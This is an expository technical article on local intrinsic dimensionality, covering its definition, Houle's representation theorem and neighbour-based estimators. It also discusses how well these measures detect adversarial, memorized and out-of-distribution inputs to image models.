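# Local intrinsic dimensionality of individual inputs and its use to detect adversarial, memorized and out-of-distribution data

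## Background: why give a single input a dimension

The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of a data point is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data spread out from it. The exact definition is based on how fast probability mass accumulates as the distance from the point grows. Statisticians have estimated the dimensions of whole datasets for decades. Machine-learning researchers became interested in the local version because an unusual dimension might reveal an unusual input, such as an image altered to fool a classifier or one that an image generator has copied from its training data.

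### The manifold picture

A grayscale image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. One standard test set in this field consists of 698 such images of the same sculpted face. Only the camera position (two degrees of freedom) and the lighting (one) change between images. Three numbers are therefore enough to identify each image, and as they vary, the image moves along a curved three-dimensional surface inside the 4,096-dimensional space.

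Mathematicians call such a sheet a manifold, which is a set that can be described near any of its points with a fixed number of coordinates. That number is the intrinsic dimension, here 3, and the number of pixels is the ambient dimension. *GradID* (2025) gives the example of a crumpled sheet of paper in a room. The paper has two dimensions, although locating a point on it in the room takes three coordinates.

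The manifold hypothesis extends this description to data in general, including photographs taken under uncontrolled conditions. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) gives two decent arguments for it in the case of images, while granting that the hypothesis is controversial. First, pixels chosen at random almost never form a meaningful image, so meaningful images must occupy a tiny part of the space. Second, slightly changing the contrast or brightness of a meaningful image produces another meaningful image close to it. If the hypothesis holds, the manifold must be curved. A flat sheet would contain the average of any two of its members, but the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image, as *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) points out.

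Dimension is hard to measure from data, even for the sculpted face. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, compared eight methods on the 698 images. Six gave values between 3.49 and 5.86. The other two, which had been among the best on synthetic data of known dimension, gave 10.05 and 25.71. For 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, where the accepted guess is between 8 and 11, the same eight methods gave values from 7.92 to 84.66. The digit estimates can't be checked against a true value, because nobody knows in how many independent ways a handwritten 1 can vary.

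### A dimension for the dataset, or one for each point

So far, dimension has been a property of a whole dataset. A single number describes a mixed collection of images poorly, because different images have different dimensions. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) explains dimension through constraints. If the ambient space has *d* dimensions and *ℓ* independent constraints apply near a point, then *d* − *ℓ* directions remain in which the point can move without leaving the data. A picture with many complex features has more of these directions than a plain one, because more of its parts can shift or change colour while the whole stays coherent.

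*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) proposes that image data lie on several separate manifolds, which can each have a different dimension, rather than on a single manifold. Its experiments support this hypothesis and also show that classes of higher intrinsic dimension are harder to classify.

When data lie on several manifolds, a single dimension for the whole dataset reveals little about individual inputs. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, note that under the Hausdorff dimension, a standard definition for whole sets, a union of manifolds has the dimension of its highest-dimensional member. Nine curves and a solid ball together therefore count as three-dimensional. In practice, analysts often compute a value at every point and then average, which also hides a single unusual point. Local dimension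 avoids this because it describes each point separately. A point on a circle in the plane has a local dimension of 1, whatever else the dataset contains.

Dimension can distinguish inputs that simpler measures, such as how crowded the neighbourhood is, cannot. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a drawing of a normal point and an adversarial one, each with 50 neighbours close by at the same average distance, 0.19. Measures of density could not tell the two apart. The LID estimates were about 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one, because the estimate depends on how the neighbours' distances are distributed and not just on how many neighbours there are. The example was constructed, so it does not establish that real attacks look like this.

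### Layer activations as coordinates

Images can also be compared using a neural network's internal values instead of pixels. A network that classifies images works in layers, and each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations. A layer with 512 units assigns every image a point in a 512-dimensional space, where one can measure the distance between two images as in pixel space. This distance is usually more meaningful, because two photographs of one object from different sides may be far apart in pixel space, but a good classifier has to bring them together in some layer before it gives them the same label.

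In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave an early reason to treat a layer as a space rather than a set of separate units. They collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, then those that most strongly activated a random combination of units. The images within each collection shared recognizable features to a similar degree. The information a layer encodes about an image seems to reside in the space as a whole, so it makes sense to study distances in that space.

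The drawback is that an image then has several LIDs, one in pixel space and one at every layer, and Ma and colleagues used the values from many layers at once. Schulte and Rügamer point out a more serious problem. Nearly all standard layers are Lipschitz maps, meaning that they stretch distances by at most some fixed factor, and such maps cannot raise the dimension at a point. The true dimension can therefore only stay level or fall from layer to layer, but published estimates mostly rise through the early layers before they fall. A constant bias cannot explain this rise, so the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms.

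The proof covers only points drawn from the data distribution, not inputs that an attacker has moved off it. The estimates can still be useful for detection, because a number can separate two groups of inputs without being the dimension of anything. For the same reason, a detector's success is weak evidence about geometry.

### Five terms for what can go wrong

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term, start from a correctly classified image *x* and a wrong label, and search for the smallest change *r* that makes the classifier give *x* + *r* the wrong label while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. In contrast,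 a classifier still got 51% of the digits right after random noise of size 1 had left them hardly readable to a person. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) therefore describe such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

*Data poisoning* is tampering with the training data, by altering inputs or flipping labels, to damage the resulting model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes it from evasion, which is an attack on a finished model. Altering a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit is evasion, while adding mislabelled stop signs to the training set is poisoning. The difference matters for any method that compares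 a point with its neighbours, because poisoned points are in the data from which the neighbours are drawn.

The remaining terms require *generative models*. A generative model is a probability distribution that a computer has learned from examples, and from which it can draw new ones. Two kinds come up repeatedly:

- A normalizing flow is a learned, invertible map that carries simple random noise onto data. Because the map runs both ways and one can compute how much it stretches or squeezes volume, one can also compute the probability density that the model assigns to any given input. That density is the input's likelihood.
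- A diffusion model relies on a process that gradually adds noise to data until only noise is left. A network learns the score function, which is the gradient of the log density of the noised data: it gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and uses the score to run the process backwards. Likelihoods are available here too, with more computation.

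A *memorized example* is a training example that a model reproduces or fits individually, instead of learning what it shares with other examples. A generated image may match a training image exactly, or it may repeat the layout, style or one object with different colours and textures. Ross and colleagues count both as memorization, and both can expose private data or infringe copyright.

An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* comes from a different source than the training data, such as a handwritten digit given to a model trained on pictures of clothing. This can happen without anyone intending harm. The danger is that the model gives a confident answer that its training doesn't support.

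### Scoring a detector

A detector for adversarial, memorized or out-of-distribution inputs gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of bad inputs that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a random bad input scores above a random good one. An AUC of 50% is chance, 100% is perfect separation, and 0% means that every bad input scores below every good one.

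Researchers like the AUC because it needs no choice of threshold, but this can also make it misleading. Suppose a detector flags high-scoring inputs, and 10% of clean inputs score higher than every adversarial input while the other 90% score lower than all of them. The AUC is 90%, yet at any false-positive rate below 10% the detector catches no adversarial inputs. A deployed detector has to work at low false-positive rates. For example, if a service receives a million images of which 100 are adversarial, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate raises 90 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones.

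This happens with real methods. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks that predict whether a given example was in a model's training set. One simple attack predicts that it was if the model's error on the example is low. This attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced test, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no training examples at all. Its most confident 1% of predictions were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Conversely, an attack that identifies 0.1% of the training examples with certainty and guesses on the rest has an AUC of only about 51%, even though it completely breaches the privacy of those few people. *ImpMIA* (2025) reported two attacks with the same AUC, about 0.81, one of which failed at low false-positive rates.

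Ma and colleagues used both clean and randomly noised images as negatives, the inputs their detector should not flag. Without the noised images, a detector could score well merely by detecting any change to the pixels, adversarial or not.

### High for some, low for others

Unusually high LID is supposedly a sign of adversarial inputs, and unusually low LID a sign of memorized examples. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial inputs as lying in "low-probability (high-dimensional)" pockets, Ma and colleagues later reported LID measurements supporting the claim, and *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) adopts it in its work on speech. Ross and colleagues trace memorization to a model whose learned manifold has too few dimensions at the memorized example, and *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension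 Estimation* (2026) builds a test for memorization on that idea.

For out-of-distribution inputs, likelihood matters as well as LID. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that a model trained on pictures of clothing can assign higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, although it never generates a digit. The paper's explanation is that the digits have a high likelihood but a low LID. *GradID* predicts a *lower* dimension for adversarial inputs than for natural ones when one measures dimension on gradients computed from the network, not on the inputs.

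Part of the conflict arises because the groups measured different things. Ma and colleagues estimated LID from an input's distances to a few neighbours in successive layers of a network, then trained a detector on those estimates. Kamkari and colleagues and Ross and colleagues used the dimension of the manifold learned by a generative model, without using neighbours. All three groups use the term "LID" and appeal to the same theoretical quantity, a limit at a single point that cannot be observed directly. But their values may not share a common scale, so a high value for an adversarial image and a low value for a memorized one may not be directly comparable. How well each measure approximates the theoretical quantity depends on how that limit is defined.

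## The definition: how fast the neighbourhood fills up

The definition of LID starts from the volumes of balls. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a solid ball multiplies its volume by 8. In *m* dimensions, volume grows in proportion to *r*ᵐ. Anyone who knows the radii *r*₁ and *r*₂ of two balls and their volumes *V*₁ and *V*₂ can therefore work out the dimension:

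*m* = ln(*V*₂/*V*₁) / ln(*r*₂/*r*₁)

For the solid ball, this gives ln 8 / ln 2 = 3.

### From counting points to measuring probability

A dataset has no volume, but one can count the points inside a ball. Karger and Ruhl did this in 2002 to analyse how long a nearest-neighbour search takes. Such a search widens its radius until it has found enough points, and it becomes slow if each widening brings in far too many. As Houle (2015) explains in *Inlierness, Outlierness, Hubness and Discriminability*, they considered the largest factor by which the count can grow when the radius doubles, across every query point and every radius whose ball holds some minimum number of points. The base-2 logarithm of that factor is the *expansion dimension*. If the factor is 4, for example, the expansion dimension is 2.

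This is a worst case over the whole dataset, so one unusual spot can determine the value for all of it. Even for one-dimensional data, the growth factor can rise with the logarithm of the number of points.

Houle's version uses a single fixed reference point and replaces the count with a probability. *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* describes this as extending the expansion dimension to continuous distance distributions. *LDReg* (2024), a paper on training networks without labels, explains where the probability comes from. Each random draw from the process that generates the data also gives a random distance from the fixed point *x*. The distance distribution *F*(*r*) is the probability that this distance is at most *r*. It is a property of the process, so it doesn't depend on which sample someone collected.

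*F*(*r*) now takes the place of the volume. With two radii that are almost equal, *r* and (1 + *ε*)*r*, the formula for *m* becomes

ID(*r*) = limit, as *ε* → 0, of ln(*F*((1 + *ε*)*r*) / *F*(*r*)) / ln(1 + *ε*)

Suppose *F*(*r*) is positive and *F* has a derivative *F*′ at *r*. For small *ε*, *F*((1 + *ε*)*r*) is close to *F*(*r*) + *εrF*′(*r*), so the logarithm on top is close to *εrF*′(*r*)/*F*(*r*). The logarithm underneath is close to *ε*. The two factors of *ε* cancel, which leaves

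ID(*r*) = *r* *F*′(*r*) / *F*(*r*)

The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of the point *x* is the limit of ID(*r*) as *r* tends to 0. Much of the confusion about LID comes from mixing up this limit with ID(*r*), which is the value at one radius.

The formula gives the slope of ln *F* plotted against ln *r*. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, read it as the probability density at distance *r* divided by the average density of distances up to *r*. Houle also derived it from a question about search, asking by what percentage the probability grows when the radius grows by 1%. The growth is about 1% where ID(*r*) is 1 and about 10% where it is 10. At 10, distance is a poor way to tell near points from slightly farther ones. Houle called this growth rate "indiscriminability" and proved that it equals the dimension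 formula.

### The representation theorem

Nothing so far guarantees that the limit describes *F* at any positive radius. Houle's representation theorem supplies the connection. For two small radii *r* and *w*,

*F*(*r*)/*F*(*w*) = (*r*/*w*)^LID × *G*

where the correction factor *G* is the exponential of the integral, from *r* to *w*, of (LID − ID(*t*))/*t*.

The proof starts from the definition, which gives *F*′(*t*)/*F*(*t*) = ID(*t*)/*t*. Integrating both sides from *r* to *w* turns the left side into ln *F*(*w*) − ln *F*(*r*). If ID(*t*) equalled LID at every radius in between, the right side would be LID × ln(*w*/*r*), and the ratio of probabilities would be an exact power of the ratio of radii. *G* corrects for any difference between ID(*t*) and LID over that range.

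As *w* shrinks to 0, *G* tends to 1, provided *r* stays within a fixed proportion of *w*, say between a hundredth of *w* and *w*. At small enough radii, ID(*t*) differs from LID by less than any chosen amount *η*, so the integral is at most *η* × ln(*w*/*r*) in size. This bound tends to 0 because ln(*w*/*r*) stays bounded while *η* can be made as small as we like. If *r* shrinks much faster than *w*, ln(*w*/*r*) grows without limit, and this argument no longer shows that *G* tends to 1.

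The theorem gives no bound on how small the radii have to be. For example, if *F*(*r*) is proportional to *r*² ln(1/*r*) near a point, then ID(*r*) = 2 − 1/ln(1/*r*) and the LID is 2. But ID(*r*) is only 1.86 at a radius of one thousandth and 1.93 at one millionth.

### Nearest neighbours as extreme events

In a sample of *n* points, the distance from *x* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour is close to the radius at which *F*(*r*) = *k*/*n*. Neighbour distances therefore come from the lower tail of *F*, and for a fixed *k* they lie farther down the tail as the sample grows. The 20 nearest neighbours come from the lowest 2% of the distance distribution in a sample of 1,000 points, and from the lowest 0.002% in a sample of a million.

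Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that studies such tails, usually the upper ones, because it is often applied to large events such as floods and storms. In the 1930s Karamata proved one of its oldest results, that a large class of tails can be written as a power multiplied by a slowly changing factor. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (2024) describes Houle's theorem as the analogue of Karamata's. Houle matched the two representations term by term and found that Karamata's exponent equals the LID.

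LID determines how the distances from *x* to its neighbours are distributed. Of the points within a small radius *w* of *x*, the fraction that also lie within a smaller radius *r* is *F*(*r*)/*F*(*w*), which is close to (*r*/*w*)^LID. With an LID of 1, half of the neighbours lie within *w*/2 of *x*. With an LID of 2, a quarter do, and with an LID of 10, only one in 1,024 does. Half of the neighbours at an LID of 10 lie between 93% and 100% of the distance *w* from *x*. A high LID therefore means that the neighbours are all about equally far away. Estimators infer LID from the distribution of these distances.

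*On the Use of Bagging for Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation* (2026) states that, under smoothness assumptions, LID "fully and uniquely" characterizes the limiting tail for a chosen point and distance measure. This is true of the tail's shape but not its scale, because the theorem only concerns ratios. For example, multiplying all distances by 1,000 leaves the LID unchanged.

### The definition on hard cases

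Suppose the data are uniform on a flat *m*-dimensional surface. For every radius *r* at which the ball stays within the edge of the surface, *F*(*r*) = *cr*ᵐ for some constant *c*. Its derivative is *F*′(*r*) = *cmr*ᵐ⁻¹, so ID(*r*) = *m*.

Curvature changes the values at positive radii but not the limit. For points spread evenly on a circle of radius 1, the fraction within straight-line distance *r* of a given point is (2/π) arcsin(*r*/2), so ID(*r*) is about 1.10 at *r* = 1 and 1.0008 at *r* = 0.1, with a limit of 1. The data don't have to be uniform either. On a smooth surface, the limit still equals the surface's dimension if the density is continuous near the point and positive there, because the density is then nearly constant in a small enough ball.

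Suppose the data lie on a line, with a density proportional to |*x*|ᵖ near 0, where *p* is greater than −1. The probability within *r* of the origin is proportional to *r*ᵖ⁺¹, so ID(*r*) = 1 + *p* at all small radii. With *p* = 1 the LID at the origin is 2, and with *p* = −0.5 it is 0.5. But the line is one-dimensional, so one number is enough to locate any point on it. This contradicts a common description of LID, also used by Weerasinghe and colleagues, as the minimum number of latent variables needed to represent a point.

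At every other point of the line, the density is positive and the LID is 1. But the origin still affects ID(*r*) at these points when *r* is large enough. For *p* = 1 and a point at distance *h* from the origin, ID(*r*) is exactly 1 while *r* is less than *h*. Past that radius it equals 2*r*²/(*h*² + *r*²), which is already 1.8 at *r* = 3*h*. If the nearest data points were that far away, the estimated dimension would be near 2, although the LID at the point is 1.

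**A line crossing a plane.** Where data on a line and data on a plane meet, the probability in a ball around the crossing point is the sum of the two contributions, *F*(*r*) = *ar* + *br*². This gives

ID(*r*) = (*a* + 2*br*) / (*a* + *br*)

ID(*r*) is an average of 1 and 2, weighted by the line's and the plane's shares of the probability in the ball. At *r* = *a*/*b* the shares are equal and ID(*r*) is 1.5. As *r* tends to 0, *r*² shrinks faster than *r*, so the line's share tends to 100% and the LID is 1.

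As *r* shrinks to zero, ID(*r*) approaches 1, the dimension of the line, however small the line's share of the data. Suppose that 99% of the data are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, and 1% along a segment of length 2 that crosses the disc at its centre. Then *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.99. At a radius of 0.1, ID(*r*) is still 1.91. It falls to 1.5 at a radius of about 0.01, but only about one data point in 5,000 is that close to the centre, so in a sample of ordinary size the centre would look two-dimensional.

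A point with no data around it has no LID. If *x* lies at a positive distance from all the places where data can occur, then *F*(*r*) = 0 for all small *r*. The formula becomes 0/0, and Houle defines ID(*r*) only where *F*(*r*) is positive, so there is no limit to take. ID(*r*) can still have a value at larger radii, where the ball has reached the data. If the data lie exactly on the manifold, no off-manifold point has an LID. A little noise in every direction would make the limit exist, but it would equal the ambient dimension everywhere, on and off the manifold.

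A similar problem arises if we treat a finite dataset as the whole distribution. *F* is then a step function, whose slope is 0 between the steps and undefined at them. LID is therefore a property of the distribution the data were drawn from, and we can only estimate it from the dataset.

Suppose the process produces exact copies of *x* with probability *q*, and otherwise produces points spread over an *m*-dimensional surface around it. This violates Houle's assumption of a continuous distance distribution, but the formula still works at positive radii. Here *F*(*r*) = *q* + *cr*ᵐ, so ID(*r*) = *mcr*ᵐ/(*q* + *cr*ᵐ), which tends to 0 as *r* shrinks to 0. As with the line and the plane, the limit is the lowest dimension present, which here is the 0 dimension of a single point.

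The limit can also fail to exist where data are plentiful. If *F*(*r*) is proportional to *r*² × (1 + 0.5 sin(ln *r*)), the pattern repeats at ever smaller scales, so ID(*r*) keeps oscillating between about 1.42 and 2.58 as *r* approaches 0.

### Neither manifold dimension nor density

*On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) instead defines LID as the dimension of the submanifold to which a data point belongs. The two definitions agree wherever the data have a continuous, positive density on a smooth manifold, which is probably why people often treat them as one. They differ at the origin of the line with density |*x*|ᵖ, where the submanifold definition gives 1. At the crossing of the line and the plane, the submanifold definition needs an extra rule, because the point belongs to both.

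Houle proved a weaker link that holds for sets as a whole. Under smoothness conditions at almost every point, the Hausdorff dimension of a manifold lies between the lowest and the highest LID of its points. For example, the line with density |*x*|ᵖ and *p* = 1 has dimension 1, and its lowest and highest LIDs are 1 and 2. The theorem does not apply to individual points, which are what a detector has to judge.

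LID can exceed the number of coordinates. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) constructs three sets of points in the plane for which *F*(*r*) is exactly *r*, *r*² and *r*⁴, so the LIDs at the centre are 1, 2 and 4. A density that grows as the square of the distance from the centre gives an LID of 4. No manifold in a plane has four dimensions, but the neighbours in this set are as concentrated towards the outer edge as they would be in uniform four-dimensional data.

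LID also depends on the distance measure. Squaring every distance, a common shortcut in computing, halves the LID of every point, even though the data and the order of the neighbours stay the same.

Hashem, Rashidi and colleagues report in *Characteristics of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality (LID) in Subspaces* that the LID of a query point can fall substantially when a dataset gains more features. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the limit itself can't fall. An extra feature never shortens a distance, so *F*(*r*) falls or stays the same at every radius, and a smaller *F* near 0 means an equal or higher LID, as long as both limits exist. But ID(*r*) at positive radii can easily fall. Suppose the distances along one feature run from 0 to 1 with *F*(*r*) = *r*⁵, so that ID(*r*) is 5. If we add an independent second feature that is uniform between −1,000 and 1,000, the ten nearest of 1,000 points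 lie within a distance of about 10 from the query. At that distance, the second feature accounts for nearly all of the distance and ID(*r*) is about 1, even though the limit has risen from 5 to 6.

Density is a different quantity from LID. In one dimension, a normal distribution is about 90 times as dense at its centre as it is three standard deviations out, yet the LID is 1 in both places. The density only sets the constant in front of *r*, and the formula divides that constant out. ID(*r*) does differ between the two places at positive radii. At a radius of 0.3 standard deviations, it is 0.97 at the centre and 1.22 in the tail. Houle proposed using such departures from the limit to grade points as inliers or outliers. A point is an inlier if ID(*r*) is below the LID, which means the data thin out with distance, and an outlier if ID(*r*) is above it, which means the data become denser farther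 away.

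## Estimating it from a few neighbours

A *neighbour estimate* estimates the LID at a point from the distances to its *k* nearest neighbours in a sample. By the power law from the representation theorem, a fraction of about (*r*/*w*)^LID of the neighbours within a small radius *w* also lie within a smaller radius *r*. The LID therefore determines how likely a given set of distances is, and the usual estimate is the value that makes the observed distances most likely.

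### The maximum-likelihood formula

Let *m* stand for the unknown LID, and suppose that the power law holds exactly up to *w*. Differentiating (*r*/*w*)ᵐ gives the probability density of a neighbour's distance, (*m*/*w*)(*r*/*w*)ᵐ⁻¹. For *k* independent distances *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, the logarithm of their joint density is

*k* ln *m* + (*m* − 1) × [sum of ln(*r*ᵢ/*w*)] − *k* ln *w*

The first term grows with *m*. The second falls, because the logarithms are negative. The two balance where the derivative, *k*/*m* + [sum of ln(*r*ᵢ/*w*)], is zero. In practice *w* is the distance to the farthest of the *k* neighbours, which gives

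estimate = −1 / [mean of ln(*r*ᵢ/*r*ₖ)]

Statisticians call this the Hill estimator and use it to measure how heavy the tail of a distribution is. *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* derives it from extreme-value theory. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux describe how Levina and Bickel had already derived nearly the same formula in 2004 by treating the neighbours as a Poisson process, meaning points scattered independently at a locally constant density. Levina and Bickel's version divides the sum by *k* − 1 instead of *k*.

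Suppose a point has *k* = 5 neighbours at relative distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The logarithms are −0.693, −0.357, −0.223, −0.105 and 0, which add up to −1.378. Dividing *k* by 1.378 gives an estimate of 3.63. Levina and Bickel's version uses *k* − 1 instead and gives 2.90, and a version with *k* − 2 gives 2.18.

The *k* − 1 appears because the farthest neighbour always contributes ln 1 = 0, so only the other *k* − 1 distances add to the sum. The *k* − 2 removes the bias that comes from taking an inverse. Under the power law, −ln(*r*/*w*) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/*m*. The average of several such values is correct on average, but its inverse is too high on average, because an average that is too small raises the inverse by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. On average, the first formula gives *k*/(*k* − 2) times the true value,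 which is 67% too high for five neighbours and 11% too high for 20. A detector that uses the same *k* for every input doesn't need either correction, because multiplying every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of the inputs or the AUC.

The nearest neighbour has the most influence on the estimate. If we move it from 0.5 to 0.3 and leave the other four where they are, the first estimate falls from 3.63 to 2.65. A change of this size could easily happen by chance. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ratio of the *j*-th to the *k*-th neighbour distance, raised to the power *m*, follows a Beta distribution with parameters *j* and *k* − *j*. In three dimensions, the distance to the nearest of five neighbours is therefore between 23% and 81% of the distance to the fifth in nine samples out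 of ten. If the nearest neighbour is an exact copy of the point, its distance is 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the estimate falls to 0 unless the software leaves the copy out.

### How far off a single estimate can be

For large *k*, the variance of the estimate is LID²/*k*, so its standard deviation is LID/√*k*. With 20 neighbours, the standard deviation is about 22% of the true LID, or 2.2 for an LID of 10 and 11.2 for an LID of 50. The estimate is therefore noisiest in absolute terms when the LID is high, as it supposedly is for adversarial inputs.

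*Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* turns this variance into a confidence interval. For an estimate of 10, the 95% interval runs from 7.0 to 17.8 with 20 neighbours and from 8.4 to 12.4 with 100. These intervals assume that the power law holds exactly within the neighbourhood, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Suppose every clean input has an LID of 10 and every bad input has an LID of 12. Exact measurements would separate them perfectly, with an AUC of 100%, but estimates from 20 neighbours give an AUC of about 71%, and estimates from 100 neighbours give about 90%. For a given number of neighbours, the AUC depends only on the ratio of the two LIDs, so values of 50 and 60 would be equally hard to separate.

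### Why not just use more neighbours

Using more neighbours reduces the noise, but the additional neighbours are farther away, where ID(*r*) may differ from the LID. In high dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far away. For data spread uniformly over a 20-dimensional ball with the point at its centre, the 20th neighbour among 100 points lies at about 92% of the ball's radius. Among 50,000 points it lies at about 68%, and it would take about 21 million points to bring it within half the radius.

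In this example, the distance causes no error because the power law holds all the way to the edge of the ball. Real data depart from the power law because they curve, become sparser in places and have boundaries. *On the Use of Bagging for Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation* measured the resulting error on synthetic datasets of 2,500 points with known dimensions, trying nine values of *k* between 5 and 72 for each dataset and keeping the one with the smallest error. The table gives the results for the maximum-likelihood formula on four of the 19 datasets. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the variance and the squared bias.

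| Data | True dimension | Best *k* | Variance | Squared bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped sheet | 2 | 72 | 0.067 | 0.0006 | 0.26 |
| Surface of a sphere | 10 | 72 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Cube | 20 | 19 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 5.5 |
| Cube in 100 coordinates | 30 | 14 | 38.5 | 69.9 | 10.4 |

By the variance formula, higher dimensions need more neighbours, but the best *k* falls because the bias grows even faster. In a 20-dimensional cube, nearly every point is close to some face, so a growing ball of radius *r* around it soon extends outside the cube. The probability inside the ball then grows more slowly than *r*²⁰, which lowers the estimate. These errors are also optimistic, because choosing the best *k* required knowing the true dimension, which is unknown for real data.

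### Neighbours from a minibatch

Searching a whole training set for neighbours is slow, so some methods search a small random part of it, called a minibatch. The detector of Ma and colleagues, for example, takes 20 neighbours from batches of 100. Neighbours found this way are less local. The 20th neighbour in a batch of 100 is at the radius that contains about 20% of all the data, whereas the theory describes only the extreme lower tail of distances. This would not reduce accuracy if the power law held at every distance, because the noise depends on *k* and not on the size of the sample.

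For normally distributed data in 20 dimensions, the true LID at the centre is 20. Estimates from the 20 nearest neighbours, corrected for small-sample bias, average about 15.8 when the neighbours come from 50,000 points and about 9.6 when they come from 100. Averaging estimates over many batches of 100 reduces the noise, but the average stays near 9.6, which is roughly what the 10,000 nearest points of the full dataset would give.

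Batches also mix classes. If a dataset has ten equally common classes, a batch of 100 contains about ten images of each, so at least about half of an image's 20 neighbours must come from other classes, however well separated the classes are. The estimate may still help to tell inputs apart, but it describes how the whole dataset is arranged around the input more than the input's immediate surroundings.

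### Other ways to use the neighbours

*Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* proposes three alternatives to maximum likelihood:

- The method of moments uses the average distance. Under the power law, this average is *w* × *m*/(*m* + 1), so *m* is the average divided by the gap between *w* and the average. The five distances from the example average 0.78, which gives 0.78/0.22, or 3.55. Moving the nearest neighbour to 0.3 lowers this to 2.85, a slightly smaller drop than with maximum likelihood. The variance is also almost the same, less than 1% higher at an LID of 10.
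- Probability-weighted moments first multiply each distance by a power of the fraction of the sample that lies closer, which gives the outer neighbours more weight. With the first power and only five distances, the result depends on whether that fraction counts the neighbour itself. It is 1.3 if not, and a meaningless −16 if so.
- Estimators based on regularly varying functions compare the number of points in balls of different sizes. In the example, doubling the radius from 0.5 to 1 raises the count from 1 to 5, so the estimate is log₂ 5, or 2.32. With two balls and a doubled radius, this is Karger and Ruhl's expansion dimension. With one ball for every neighbour, it approaches the maximum-likelihood formula as the sample grows.

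In the paper's experiments, maximum likelihood and the method of moments had lower variance and converged faster than the other local estimators. They still generally need more than 100 neighbours to converge, according to *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation within Tight Localities* (Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues, 2022). Outlier detectors typically use 20 or fewer.

Their own estimator, first published in 2019, gets more information from a small neighbourhood by also using the distances between neighbours. Twenty neighbours have 190 such distances. Simply computing an estimate at each neighbour and combining the results fails, because a neighbour near the edge of the ball has many of its own nearest neighbours outside the ball. Including those points enlarges the neighbourhood, and ignoring them biases the estimate strongly downwards, which the paper calls clipping.

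The solution is to measure distances with a ball whose centre moves. The ball starts with radius 0 at one of the neighbours, and its centre moves towards the original point as it grows. At full radius it coincides with the original neighbourhood, so it never extends beyond that neighbourhood. The radius at which the ball touches another neighbour replaces the distance between the two neighbours. The estimator repeats this from every neighbour and from each neighbour's mirror image on the other side of the point, then applies maximum likelihood to all the resulting distances. This is valid if the LID changes continuously around the point.

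Amsaleg and colleagues report that the estimator has notably smaller variance than existing ones at a similar bias, with as few as 20 neighbours. The bagging experiments also tested it, and their results support the claim only in part. With the best *k* for each method, its mean squared error was lower than that of maximum likelihood on the S-shaped sheet (0.030 against 0.068), but higher on 20-dimensional normal data (29.8 against 23.8) and on the 24-dimensional surface of a cube (49.5 against 45.1). On the cube, the variance fell but the bias rose by more.

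This estimator also has a drawback for detecting unusual inputs, because most of the distances it uses are between neighbours and don't involve the input itself. Amsaleg and colleagues report that it is more robust than standard estimators near an outlier. That helps in measuring the surrounding data, but a detector needs an estimate that changes when the input doesn't belong with that data.

*ABID* (Thordsen and Schubert, 2020) estimates dimension from the angles between neighbours, as seen from the point, instead of from distances. If the neighbours lie in random directions in *m* dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between two of them averages 1/*m*, so nearly perpendicular neighbours indicate a high dimension. Local principal component analysis counts the directions in which the neighbours vary noticeably, and this count can't exceed the number of neighbours.

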